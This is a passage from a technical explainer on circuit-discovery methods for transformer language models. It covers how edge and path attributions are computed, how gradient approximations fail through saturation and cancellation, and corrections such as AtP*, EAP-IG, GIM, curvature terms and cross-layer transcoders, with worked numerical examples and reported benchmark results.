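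Double counting can also make a direct connection appear where none exists. If *v* were 3*w*, the total slope from *u* to *v* would still be 6, and a threshold might well keep an edge between them. That edge would be spurious, since *v* doesn't read directly from *u* and patching the edge would change nothing.

Marks and colleagues correct for this by subtraction. They first compute the total slope from *u* to *v*, then subtract the slope along each indirect route, which is the product of the slopes of its two steps:

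direct slope = slope of *v* in *u* − sum over each *w* of (slope of *v* in *w*) × (slope of *w* in *u*)

In the example this gives 7 − 3 × 2 = 1, which is correct. For vectors, the slopes become Jacobians and the products become matrix products. To get the edge's effect on the metric, they multiply the direct slope by the change in *u* and by the gradient of the metric at *v*. They then drop edges with small effects, using a separate threshold from the one for nodes.

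The correction is needed for edges from the residual stream at one layer to the residual stream at the next. Some information stays in the stream, while some goes through the attention or MLP in between and comes back. Marks and colleagues worked with Pythia-70M, a small model in which attention and the MLP run in parallel within each layer, so no route within a layer passes through both. In GPT-2, the MLP reads the output of attention in the same layer. A route through both would appear in two of the products of total slopes, so subtracting those products would remove it twice. The formula would need to be adjusted for such a model.

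Another solution is to block the indirect routes during the backward pass with a stop-gradient, which treats the outputs of the MLPs between *u* and *v* as constants so that no gradient flows through them. In the example, holding *w* constant gives a slope of 1 without any subtraction. *ADAG* (2026), a system for describing attribution graphs automatically, uses this method for edges between MLP neurons.

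Arora and colleagues tested whether direct effects give better circuits. They took the 1,000 highest-scoring MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B on subject–verb agreement, which produced up to 500,000 candidate edges per example. They scored these edges in three ways: with a modified gradient called RelP and stop-gradients, with RelP alone, and with integrated gradients, following Hanna and colleagues. For each method, they kept only the strongest edges and measured how well the remaining circuit reproduced the model's behaviour.

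RelP with stop-gradients gave the best trade-off between circuit size and performance, reaching over 80% faithfulness with about 100,000 edges. The other RelP version differed only in lacking the stop-gradients, so the better result is good evidence that indirect routes had been distorting the edge scores, at least on this task. Although faithful, a circuit with 100,000 edges is too large for anyone to read.

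The choice may matter less for ranking nodes. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) scored each neuron in Pythia-1B with the gradient blocked at all other MLP layers, then again without the blocks. Its conclusion that the circuit becomes sparse held either way. In principle, though, the blocked version can miss a neuron that acts mainly through later MLPs, so the total effect is normally the better measure of whether a neuron matters at all.

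Whether an effect counts as direct also depends on what the graph includes. Arora and colleagues use only MLP neurons as nodes, so an edge between two neurons may run through an attention head that moves information between tokens. In a graph with heads as nodes, the same connection would be indirect. The effect of *u* on *v* can therefore be direct in one paper's graph and indirect in another's, even if both papers describe the same computation in the model.

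### Attribution flow

The contribution of one neuron to another is hard to interpret without knowing how much the second one matters. Adding 0.5 to a neuron that has no influence on the output accomplishes nothing. Arora and colleagues therefore convert each contribution into a share of the receiving neuron's score, which they call attribution flow:

flow from *u* to *v* = (*u*'s contribution to *v*'s activation ÷ *v*'s activation) × *v*'s score

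Suppose *v* has an activation of 2.0 and a score of 0.8, and *u* contributes 0.5 to that activation. This is a quarter of the activation, so *u* gets a quarter of the score, and the flow is 0.5 ÷ 2.0 × 0.8 = 0.2. The score is in units of the metric, so flows into different neurons are comparable even if one neuron typically has activations near 0.1 and another near 10.

Dividing by the activation also handles signs. A neuron's activation can be negative and still support the right answer. If *v*'s activation is −2.0 and *u* contributes −0.5, the ratio is still a quarter, and *u* gets credit for helping to make *v* negative.

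Under RelP, the formula still works when *v*'s activation is close to zero, because the division cancels out. There, *v*'s score is its activation times the gradient of the metric at *v*, so the flow is *u*'s contribution times that gradient. In the example, the gradient is 0.8 ÷ 2.0 = 0.4, and the flow is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. However, large flows of opposite sign can enter a neuron with a small score. If one neuron adds 3 to *v*, another subtracts 2.9 and the gradient is 0.5, the flows are 1.5 and −1.45, but *v* scores only 0.05. A threshold could therefore remove *v* but keep both edges into it.

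Attribution flow thus has the same basic form as an EAP score, which multiplies a change at *v* due to *u* by the gradient at *v*. Arora and colleagues compute their flows on single prompts and use zero as the baseline for each activation, whereas EAP uses the activation's value on a corrupted prompt.

### Edges and whole paths

Even a correct set of edges doesn't fully determine how information moves. Suppose heads A and B both feed an MLP, which feeds heads C and D, and all four edges have high scores. All four paths through the MLP might matter, or the MLP's output vector could carry A's information in one direction, which only C reads, and B's in another, which only D reads. Only two of the paths matter in the second case, but the graph of edges is the same in both.

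An edge's score is ambiguous because patching the edge affects every path that contains it. Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025) point out in *IPE* that when a researcher patches the edge from one MLP to the next, the second MLP's altered output reaches every later component. The resulting score therefore measures the combined effect of all the paths through that edge.

There are too many paths to score each one separately. At each layer of GPT-2 small, a path can skip attention or enter one of 12 heads by its query, key or value, which makes 37 options. It can then go through the MLP or skip it, which doubles the options to 74. Over 12 layers, that makes 74¹², or about 2.7 × 10²², paths from the embedding to the logits, even without separating token positions. A thirteenth layer would add 5,834 edges to the existing 32,491 but multiply the number of paths by 74.

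*Localizing Model Behavior With Path Patching* (2023) describes how to test a hypothesis about particular paths by patching along them, but gives no automatic way to find those paths. Brunello and colleagues added a search with their method, Isolating Path Effects (IPE), which follows one path from the input to the logits and passes along only the change that this path causes.

Suppose a node on the path squares its input, which is 3, and the previous node supplies 1 of that 3. Removing this contribution leaves 2, so the node's output falls from 9 to 4. IPE passes the change of −5 to the next node on the path, while every component off the path still receives the original 9. It repeats this at each step up to the logits. Because IPE recomputes each node on the path instead of using a slope, it gets −5, while a gradient would give −6. The initial change can either remove the first node's message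 completely or replace it with its value on a corrupted prompt.

To avoid checking every path, IPE starts at the logits and works backwards, extending a partial path only if its effect exceeds a threshold. Brunello and colleagues acknowledge that this assumes a complete path never has a larger effect than the shorter path it extends. The assumption can fail when extensions have opposite effects. If one raises the metric by 1 and another lowers it by 1, the two may cancel in the shorter path, and the search would discard both.

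On IOI in GPT-2 small, IPE found 97.5% of the nodes in the manual circuit but only 47.6% of its edges. A method can thus find nearly all the components that earlier work identified and still miss about half of the connections, although some of the mismatch may be due to mistakes in the manual circuit.

Brunello and colleagues also tested IPE on the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, using a measure of how far a circuit's behaviour is from the full model's, where 0 is best. With corrupted-prompt replacements, IPE scored 0.02 on IOI in GPT-2 small, the same as exact edge patching and slightly better than EAP's 0.03, while random circuits scored 0.75. IPE did much worse on Qwen-2.5, scoring 0.57 on IOI, against 0.15 for EAP and 0.72 for random circuits. On multiple-choice questions in the same model, IPE scored 0.54 and EAP 0.07.

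These results don't measure what is distinctive about the method. The benchmark accepts only scores for edges, so Brunello and colleagues gave each edge the sum of the scores of the paths containing it. This discards the information about which edges belong together. They attribute the poor results on Qwen-2.5 to an incomplete search, because a model with more layers has far more paths, and IPE kept revisiting the same edges and found few new ones. A lower threshold might help, but the search would take longer.

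## When the gradient misjudges the effect, and the corrections

A gradient measures how the metric responds to a very small change, but patching usually makes a large one. The gradient's estimate can be far from the actual effect of patching if some function between the component and the output levels off, a problem called saturation. Softmax, for example, turns a head's attention scores into attention weights. Once one position has nearly all of the attention, raising its score further changes almost nothing, so the gradient is close to zero. But the corrupted prompt might lower that score enough to move the attention elsewhere and change the output a lot.

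Suppose the metric is the logistic function of one activation *x*, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which rises from 0 to 1 and is nearly flat at both ends. If *x* is 6 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, patching lowers the metric from 0.998 to 0.5, a true drop of 0.498. The slope at 6 is about 0.0025, and multiplying it by the change of 6 in *x* gives an attribution score of 0.015, about 3% of the true effect.

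One correction averages the slope over several points between the two values. At 1, 3 and 5 the average slope is 0.0828, which gives an estimate of 0.497. Another stays at 6 and also uses the second derivative, which measures how fast the slope changes. This raises the estimate there by 0.044, to 0.059.

| Estimate of the drop | Value |
|---|---|
| Slope at the clean value, 6 | 0.015 |
| Slope and curvature at 6 | 0.059 |
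| Average slope at 1, 3 and 5 | 0.497 |
| Slope at the corrupted value, 0 | 1.5 |
| True drop | 0.498 |

The curvature correction helps so little because the function is almost straight at 6, as well as almost flat. A single correction there can't account for how steep the function becomes near 0, so this method also needs several steps. Taking the gradient from the corrupted run overestimates the effect instead, because the slope is steepest at 0. The estimate is 1.5, which is larger than the function's full range.

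### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

The example applies directly to attention, because when a patch changes a single key, the attention weight on that key's position is a logistic function of its attention score. Kramár and colleagues compared attribution scores with exact patching in the open model Pythia-12B. The clean prompt asked for Barcelona's country and the corrupted prompt asked for Beijing's. Many of the components that the scores ranked far too low were queries and keys whose patches substantially changed an attention weight.

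Their improved method, AtP*, computes the softmax exactly and approximates only what comes after it. For a query, it works as follows.

1. Store the queries from the corrupted run, and the keys and attention weights from the clean run.
2. Combine the corrupted query with the clean keys and apply softmax. This gives the attention weights that the head would have after the patch.
3. Subtract these from the clean weights, then multiply the differences by the gradient of the metric with respect to the weights.

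In the logistic example, step 2 gives the exact drop of 0.498. Any remaining error comes from later parts of the model. Keys are harder to correct because one key affects the attention of every later position. A simple implementation takes time proportional to the cube of the prompt length, but Kramár and colleagues found one that scales with the square. Correcting all the queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes.

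AtP* also addresses cancellation, a separate problem from saturation. A component can affect the output both directly and through later layers, and these effects can nearly cancel if they have opposite signs. A small error in either effect can then cause a large relative error in their sum. For example, if the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, the true total is 0.10. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, making it −0.99, the score is 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

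The remedy, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and then combines the absolute scores. Suppose the model has 12 layers and the whole indirect effect passes through layer 8. Blocking layer 8 gives a score of 1.00. Blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten leaves the score at 0.01. The sum is 1.10, which GradDrop divides by 11 instead of 12 to make up for the pass that blocks the component's own layer. The result, 0.10, matches the true effect exactly only by coincidence, but the component is no longer near the bottom of the ranking.

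GradDrop can also give a high score to a component whose effects really do cancel. This matters less if researchers patch the top-ranked components afterwards, as Kramár and colleagues do.

The evidence for cancellation is suggestive but limited. GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of three badly underestimated neurons in Pythia-12B. In two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, compared with a median of 0.77 among neurons with any direct effect. The third had no direct effect, so its underestimate must have had another cause, perhaps cancellation between two indirect routes. GradDrop needs an extra backward pass per layer, or about half as many if the passes share intermediate results. It helps less when researchers average over many prompts, because cancellation depends on the prompt pair. For attention components, most of the improvement came from the softmax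 correction.

AtP* can still miss components, so Kramár and colleagues also estimate how large a missed effect could be. They set aside the highest-scoring nodes and patch random subsets of the rest. For each remaining node, they compare the average effect of the subsets that include it with that of the subsets that don't. The difference estimates the node's effect, and the variation between subsets gives an upper confidence limit. This assumes that effects roughly add up, so strong interactions between nodes could make the limit wrong.

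### Averaging the gradient along a path

AtP* computes one troublesome function exactly, while integrated gradients, the averaging method in the logistic example, can be used without knowing which function is flat. Hanna and colleagues applied integrated gradients to edges as EAP-IG, partly because the ordinary gradient can be zero for an edge that matters. They blend the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts in five proportions, run the model on each blend, and replace the clean prompt's gradient in EAP's formula with the average gradient across the blends.

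The five blends are 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% clean, which correspond to *x* = 1.2, 2.4, 3.6, 4.8 and 6 in the logistic example. The placement of the points can matter more than their number. These five give an estimate of 0.349, which is worse than the 0.497 from three points, because one of the five is at the flat clean end and none is near the steep corrupted end.

EAP-IG also moves every activation at once, whereas patching changes one and leaves the others to respond. In the earlier example of 2*a* + *bc*, the single patches had effects of 2, 1 and 1. If *a*, *b* and *c* all move from 0 to 1 together, the average slopes are 2, ½ and ½. These add up to the joint effect of 3 because *b* and *c* split the effect of their product. But the scores for *b* and *c* are only half the effect of patching each one alone.

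This may help to explain a puzzling result from Hanna and colleagues, who compared EAP and EAP-IG with exact patching of every edge in GPT-2 small on six tasks. EAP-IG's estimates did not have consistently smaller errors than EAP's, and EAP ranked the full set of edges more accurately. Yet EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful on every task, and much more faithful on some. Its scores correlated better with the exact effects, above 0.8 on every task. Scores can correlate well despite large errors, since scores that were all twice too big would still correlate perfectly. EAP-IG was also better at identifying the 50 or so most important edges, which matter most for a small circuit.

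On subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges. EAP gave too low a score to the edge from the token embedding to the first MLP, which the model needs for this task. It also selected heads without selecting any edges into them. Such heads can't carry information from the prompt, so Hanna and colleagues removed them, which left the 100- and 200-edge circuits empty. EAP-IG avoided the problem. On IOI, however, both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of around 0.6, while circuits from exact patching quickly exceeded 0.8.

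Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *EAP-GP*, blame the straight path for part of the remaining gap. On an IOI edge, they found the gradient was close to zero in the first and last fifths of the path. Their method instead builds a path step by step from the clean activation, each time moving in the direction that most quickly brings the model's output closer to its output on the corrupted prompt. It then averages the gradients at the points along this path.

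With 97.5% of GPT-2 small's edges removed, EAP-GP's IOI circuit was 80.1% faithful, compared with 62.4% for EAP-IG and 56.9% for EAP. On Greater-Than, all three methods exceeded 96%, leaving little room for improvement. EAP-GP was slower, taking 232 seconds on IOI compared with 50 for EAP-IG. Using more than five steps sometimes made circuits worse, and Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because the gradient's direction becomes unstable near the end of the path.

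An exact integral correctly gives a flat stretch no weight, because the metric doesn't change there, but five points may miss the steep part and underestimate the effect. EAP-GP seeks out steep regions and can overestimate it, because it still multiplies a plain average of the gradients by the whole distance between the clean and corrupted activations. If its points in the logistic example were 2, 1 and 0, the estimate would be 1.10, more than twice the true drop. EAP-GP's scores are therefore better read as a ranking of edges than as estimates of patching effects, and the faithfulness tests support them only as a ranking.

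### When softmax redistributes attention

Saturation makes the gradient differ from the patching effect. In another attention problem, both are zero, even though the component contributes to the output.

*GIM* (Edin, Csordás et al., 2025) gives an example with three positions. A head's attention weights are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the values at those positions are 1, 1 and 0, so the head outputs 1. If we remove the attention score of either of the first two positions, softmax moves all the attention to the other, which has the same value, so the output is still 1. If we remove both scores, the attention moves to the third position and the output falls to 0.

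This is an OR gate inside a single head. The slope of the output with respect to a position's attention score is the position's weight times the difference between its value and the head's current output. For the first position this is 0.5 × (1 − 1) = 0. Edin and colleagues prove that the slope is close to zero whenever the positions with substantial attention contribute similarly to the output. They also found that the problem is common in real models, where for many attention patterns, removing the two largest scores together had a bigger effect than the summed effects of removing each alone.

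To give such components credit, GIM recomputes softmax at a temperature of 2 in the backward pass, which spreads attention more evenly. The forward pass is unchanged. Suppose the attention scores are 5, 5 and 0. At the normal temperature, the third position gets only 0.3% of the attention, and the slope for the first score is about 0.0017. At a temperature of 2, the third position gets 3.9%, and putting the new weights into the same formula gives a slope of 0.019, about eleven times as large.

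GIM also treats the scaling factor in layer normalisation as a constant and halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities, such as an attention weight and a value. The halving would change the scores for 2*a* + *bc* to 2, ½ and ½, the same as averaging along the joint path. RelP, the modified gradient that did well in Arora and colleagues' tests of edges, also changes the backward pass.

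Edin and colleagues use a thought experiment from Judea Pearl to justify departing from single-component effects. Two soldiers shoot a prisoner, and either bullet alone would have been fatal. Neither shot made a difference given the other, but we would hold both soldiers responsible. By the same reasoning, both attention scores deserve credit because both were contributing before anyone intervened, while a backup component that becomes active only after the intervention deserves none. This is a reasonable view of responsibility, but it means that a component's high GIM score does not predict the effect of patching it alone.

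In tests that removed components from one layer at a time, GIM was generally more faithful than other gradient methods in early layers, while integrated gradients did slightly better in middle and late ones. The evidence for the temperature change is weaker. In a related test on input tokens, GIM's other two changes accounted for much of the improvement. Adding the temperature change helped in most models but sometimes hurt in Qwen-2.5 1.5B. Edin and colleagues acknowledge they can't show that the benefit comes from countering redistribution.

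### Measuring the curvature

AtP* and GIM each target particular operations in the model, whereas Zhang and Wang estimate the error for any component, whatever causes it. As given earlier, the error for a change δ in the activation is ½δᵀ*H*δ plus a remainder. The second derivatives in *H* describe the curvature of everything between the component and the output, which may differ greatly from the curvature of the component's own activation function.

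For MLP neurons in three model families, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large as the neuron's own, and the correlation between the two was 0.04. Correcting the scores with the neuron's own curvature gave errors above 750%, far larger than the errors without correction.

*H* is too large to compute for most components. An activation of 768 numbers would require nearly 590,000 second derivatives. Fortunately, the formula needs only the product *H*δ, called a Hessian-vector product, which requires one extra backward pass:

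1. Compute the gradient, keeping a record of the calculation so that the gradient can itself be differentiated.
2. Take the dot product of the gradient and δ, which gives a single number.
3. Differentiate that number with respect to the activation. The result is *H*δ.
4. Take the dot product of *H*δ and δ.

Since a positive score means a drop in the metric, the correction is

corrected score = attribution score − ½δᵀ*H*δ

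In the logistic example, this corrects the estimate from 0.015 to 0.059. The curvature is also useful for KL divergence, whose gradient on the clean run is always zero. In the earlier two-token example, the divergence rose by 0.37 but the score was 0. If we treat the difference between the two logits as the activation, the curvature term alone gives an estimate of 0.22.

Zhang and Wang also use the curvature to decide which scores to distrust. Their reliability score compares the size of the correction with the size of the original score:

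reliability score = |δᵀ*H*δ| / (2 × |attribution score|)

A high reliability score means, despite the name, that the attribution score is unreliable. In the logistic example, the reliability score is about 3, which correctly indicates a problem but greatly understates it, because the actual error is about 33 times the attribution score. The reliability score is close to that ratio only when the remainder is small.

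In Pythia-410M, flagging components with a reliability score above 0.3 caught 89% of those whose attribution scores were wrong by more than half. But it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of the flagged ones were that inaccurate. The flag is acceptable for choosing which components to check, but not for deciding which scores are wrong. The benefit of correction also depends on the cutoff. On IOI in GPT-2 small, correcting only the components above 0.1 achieved 97% of the possible improvement with 28% of the compute. In three models, a cutoff of 0.3 flagged 7% to 19% of components, but correcting them lowered the median error by only 10% to 30%.

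### One step or several

A single curvature correction can overshoot as well as fall short. Suppose the logistic activation moves from 2 to −4, the same distance as before. The true drop is 0.86, and the uncorrected score is fairly close at 0.63. The correction assumes that the sharp curvature at 2 continues all the way to −4, so it raises the estimate to 2.07, which is much less accurate.

The multi-step version divides the path into *K* equal parts and computes a new slope and curvature at the start of each. Going from 6 to 0 gives 0.449 in three steps and 0.492 in six, while the true value is 0.498. Zhang and Wang show that the upper limit on the remaining error shrinks with the square of *K* if the curvature changes smoothly.

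They tested the corrections on 14 combinations of model and task, using models from five families with between 124 million and 9 billion parameters. The metric was the log probability of the correct token. For each combination, they took the five heads with the largest exact patching effects and divided the average error on those heads by the range of the true effects. The table shows some of the results, and lower is better in every column.

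| Model and task | Attribution patching | One step | Five steps | Integrated gradients, one head at a time | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% | 3.30% | 54.71% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% | 17.26% | 34.07% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, IOI | 14.80% | 5.69% | 2.94% | 3.16% | 24.75% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.71% | 43.16% | 40.66% | 40.57% | 77.68% |
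| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% | not run | 30.56% |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual recall | 60.82% | 56.97% | 56.93% | not run | 89.50% |

On IOI, the five-step correction removed most of the error in every model except Pythia-410M. In that model, the changes in activation were too large for a single-step correction, which more than doubled the error. Five steps brought the error only slightly below the uncorrected level.

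The results on factual recall are much weaker, and curvature alone may not explain them. Integrated gradients for a single head should converge to the exact patching effect as the number of points grows, yet ten points left an error of about 40% in Gemma-2-2B. The metric may change too abruptly along the path for ten points to capture the change.

The errors are much smaller for a typical component. The median error over all heads was between 4% and 8% in four models, and one correction step reduced it to about 1% or less. For neurons scored before their activation function, the median error was around 35%, and the correction lowered it to between 12% and 16%. Scoring the same neurons after the activation function gave errors of about 4% to 6% without any correction, so choosing where to score a neuron can be more effective than correcting the score.

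Five correction steps take about the same compute as ten gradient samples. At that setting, the two methods tied on seven of nine tasks, and the multi-step correction won on the other two. Zhang and Wang argue that its real advantage is in large models. For Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, they estimate that integrated gradients would take about 25 days per task on one GPU, because ten points per head require 10,240 backward passes for each prompt.

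But this comparison omits exact patching, which gives the true effects of all 1,024 heads in only 1,024 forward passes per prompt. That is less compute than running integrated gradients for each head, and a correction is worthwhile only if it takes less compute than the patches it replaces.

Zhang and Wang keep the compute low by calculating one Hessian-vector product for all components together, which includes the interactions between them. For 2*a* + *bc*, this would change the scores from 2, 1 and 1 to 2, ½ and ½. The new scores have the right total, but the original ones were already exact for patching each component alone. Calculating a separate product for each component avoids the problem but loses most of the speed.

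### Head L4H11, and why GIM looks worse here

Most corrections barely change the overall ranking of heads, but they matter for components near the cutoff. One example is L4H11 (layer 4, head 11) in GPT-2 small, which helps detect that a name has occurred twice in an IOI sentence. Its true effect is 0.765, the 7th largest of 144 heads, but its attribution score is only 0.174, which ranks 27th. A researcher who kept the top 26 heads, the size of the manually found circuit, would have missed it.

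The reliability score for L4H11 is 1.32, well above the cutoff of 0.3. A single correction raises the head's estimated effect to 0.404. This is still about half the true value, but it moves the head up to 12th in the ranking. With the correction, the top 26 heads are the 26 that exact patching selects.

By this per-head standard, GIM had significantly higher error than plain attribution patching on the five most important heads in 12 of 13 tasks. But on a broader set of heads in Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang found that GIM reduced the typical error from 4.4% to 2.6%. So GIM is not always worse at estimating the effects of single patches, but it seems to distort the largest ones.

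Zhang and Wang point out that GIM has a different purpose, which is to find faithful circuits made of edges. In the example with two interchangeable positions, patching either attention score alone has no effect, so the correct attribution for each is 0 and GIM's higher value counts as an error. But a test of a circuit removes everything outside it at once. If both attributions were 0, a researcher would leave both positions out of the circuit, and the head's output would fall from 1 to 0. GIM's higher values could prevent this, so they can select good edges for a circuit while being poor estimates of what each component does alone.

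More accurate estimates of single effects can still lead to better circuits. Zhang and Wang computed a separate multi-step correction for each edge and tested the resulting circuits on the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues. In five of six settings, the corrected scores gave better circuits than EAP and EAP-IG on both of the benchmark's measures. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the distance between the corrected circuit's behaviour and the full model's was 0.025, against 0.035 for EAP and 0.032 for EAP-IG. The exception was IOI in Gemma-2-2B, where EAP did better than the corrected scores on this measure and EAP-IG did better on the other.

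### Learning the error from a few exact patches

If exact patches take less compute than curvature corrections, it makes sense to use some of them to correct the scores. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) introduces a method for this called GUIDED-AP. On a single prompt, many neurons in a layer often have errors with the same sign, so GUIDED-AP uses the errors of a few to help correct the rest.

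For each layer, the method works as follows.

1. Rank the neurons by the size of their attribution scores and divide them into eight equal groups.
2. Patch 64 neurons exactly, eight from each group, and subtract each one's attribution score from its true effect.
3. Take the median of these 64 differences.
4. Patch the 192 highest-scoring neurons among the rest.
5. Add the median to the scores of all the neurons that remain unpatched.

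The median works better than the mean because a few neurons have very large errors. If five differences are 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.90, the median is 0.02, which is about right for most neurons, while the mean is almost 0.20.

The sample also has to represent the neurons that remain unpatched. When Zhang and colleagues took the median from the highest-scoring neurons instead, the error was higher than with no shared correction in eight of nine settings, and it nearly doubled on IOI in Gemma-2-9B.

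They also compared the method with the alternatives on 30 IOI prompts in Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 neurons per layer. In this comparison, the error is the sum of the absolute errors divided by the sum of the absolute true effects.

| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching alone | 1.474% | 0.29 |
| Exact patching of the highest scores | 1.292% | 2.61 |
| One-step curvature correction of 256 neurons | 1.321% | 18.69 |
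| Five-step curvature correction of 256 neurons | 1.313% | 169.23 |
| GUIDED-AP, 256 exact patches | 0.952% | 2.69 |
| Exact patching of every neuron | 0% | 125.24 |

Correcting 256 neurons with five curvature steps took longer than patching all 14,336 exactly. On another model, one Hessian-vector product took as long as about 15 exact patches. These timings depend on the hardware and on how many patches run in parallel, but they make separate curvature corrections hard to recommend for neurons.

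The table also shows why a shared correction helps. Fixing the highest-scoring neurons barely reduces the total error, so most of it must come from small errors in thousands of others. On larger sets of prompts, GUIDED-AP lowered the error by 17% to 26% on three tasks in Gemma-2-9B, compared with spending the same time patching the highest-scoring neurons. In Qwen3-32B the reduction was 14% to 18%, with exact patches for only 1% of the neurons in each layer. The absolute gains are small because the original error was already below 2%. Both approaches identified the ten most important neurons almost perfectly, so someone who only wants those has little reason to use the correction.

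The gains can be larger for average effects over many prompts, because a head's error tends to be similar across prompts of the same task. Zhang and colleagues made 1,600 exact measurements of heads on 50 prompts, then added each measured head's average error to its average score on 100 new prompts. On factual recall, this lowered the error by 75% in Qwen3-8B and 79% in Qwen2.5-7B, with no exact patches on the new prompts. Using the 1,600 measurements directly as estimates of the average effects gave 6 to 15 times as much error. They project that the correction saves enough compute to offset its initial measurements after about 500 to 2,700 prompts. For analyses with fewer prompts, patching the highest-scoring heads is better.

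On IOI in Qwen2.5-7B, the same procedure increased the error by 52%. A correction helps only if it has the same sign as the head's true average error and is less than twice as large. If the true average error is 0.10, a correction of 0.15 leaves an error of 0.05, but a correction of 0.25 leaves 0.15. The procedure measures a head mainly on prompts where the head's attribution score is high, and the errors there may differ from those on other prompts. Zhang and colleagues think this probably caused the failure. Measuring each head on randomly chosen prompts would avoid the bias, but would use more of the exact patches on heads that hardly matter.

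## Tracing through a model made linear

The corrections described so far try to improve the estimate without changing the model. Researchers can also change the model so that the estimate is exact. Multiplying a linear function's slope by the change in its input gives the exact change in its output, so if every step between two nodes is linear, researchers can use the gradient to calculate exactly how much one contributes to the other.

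In a transformer, the MLPs, the attention softmax and the normalisation are non-linear. Anthropic trains a more readable substitute for the MLPs and holds the attention weights and normalisation fixed. RelP, the modified gradient that did well in Arora and colleagues' tests of edges, keeps the original model and changes only the backward pass.

### Replacing the MLPs

A transcoder is a wide network that learns to produce an MLP's output from the MLP's input. Its hidden units are features, and only a few are active on any token. Replacing the MLP with a transcoder lets a researcher trace information from feature to feature without differentiating through the MLP. A sparse autoencoder doesn't allow this, because it reconstructs an activation without replacing the computation that produced it.

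Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

feature activation = JumpReLU(encoder vector · residual stream)

reconstructed MLP output = sum, over features from this layer and earlier ones, of activation × decoder vector for this layer

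JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it is above the feature's own threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. The largest transcoder for Anthropic's 18-layer research model has 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024, has 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%.

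Cross-layer transcoders make the graphs simpler because their features can write to several layers. Models often amplify the same information over many layers, and an ordinary transcoder needs a new feature for it at each one. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", single-layer transcoders produced a path of length seven consisting only of Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer transcoder reduced them all to features in layer 1. But if the original model does go through those steps, the shorter graph misdescribes it, as Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge.

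Training a cross-layer transcoder requires a lot of compute. They estimate that it would take about 210 hours on one H100 GPU for the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, and about 3,800 hours for the 9-billion-parameter version.

### How well the replacement matches

When Ameisen and colleagues replaced every MLP in the 18-layer model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's in 50% of cases. They deliberately made the test hard by using only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The match can be much closer on other prompts. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), the replacement for a 0.6-billion-parameter model agreed with the original on 98.7% of tokens.

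A replacement model that disagrees with the original model half the time is a poor basis for explaining it, so Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each prompt. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), they freeze the attention patterns and normalisation statistics at their values from the original model's run, then add an error correction at each layer, equal to the true MLP output minus the transcoder's reconstruction. Every activation and logit then matches the original exactly.

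This match is no evidence that the transcoder is any good. A transcoder that always output zero would also match exactly, because the corrections would then contain the whole output of every MLP. The important measure is how much of the computation the corrections carry. They appear in the graph as error nodes, which have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so tracing stops there.

Two scores measure this. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) defines the replacement score as the fraction of the influence from the prompt's tokens to the target logit that travels only through non-error nodes. The completeness score is more lenient and gives partial credit for the share of important nodes' inputs that doesn't come from errors. (This differs from the circuit completeness defined earlier.) In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, the cross-layer transcoder had a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness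 score of 0.80, compared with 0.37 and 0.78 for single-layer transcoders. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports replacement and completeness scores of about 0.8 and 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B.

Good average scores don't guarantee a useful graph for a given prompt. When a user wrote a request for malware in scrambled spelling and Claude 3.5 Haiku refused it, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues could see that features related to refusal were active but couldn't trace what had activated them.

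*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) objects that the replacement score measures only how well a transcoder reconstructs the MLP outputs. It argues that a replacement model should produce the behaviour on its own and respond to perturbations the way the original does. By that standard, the 50% figure is more informative than the corrected model's exact match.

### Edges that add up

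An attribution graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors and the output logits. Each edge from a feature is the product of two numbers:

edge = activation of the earlier feature × weight from the earlier feature to the later one

The weight adds up all the linear routes between the two features, through the residual stream and through attention heads with frozen attention weights. Routes through other features appear as separate edges, so this edge is a direct effect in the sense used earlier. The baseline is zero because the edge measures what the earlier feature contributes compared with when it is inactive.

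Because every route is linear, the edges into a feature add up exactly to its pre-activation, the input to JumpReLU. Suppose a feature that promotes the answer "DAG" has four incoming edges: 1.2 from a feature for "Digital", 0.9 from one for "Analytics", −0.3 from a third feature and 0.2 from an error node. Its pre-activation is then 2.0. If its threshold is 1.0, its activation is also 2.0, and the error node accounts for a tenth of that activation.

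EAP can score all edges with one backward pass because every score measures an effect on the same metric. In an attribution graph, each edge measures an effect on a particular feature, so each feature needs its own backward pass, and the amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of active features.

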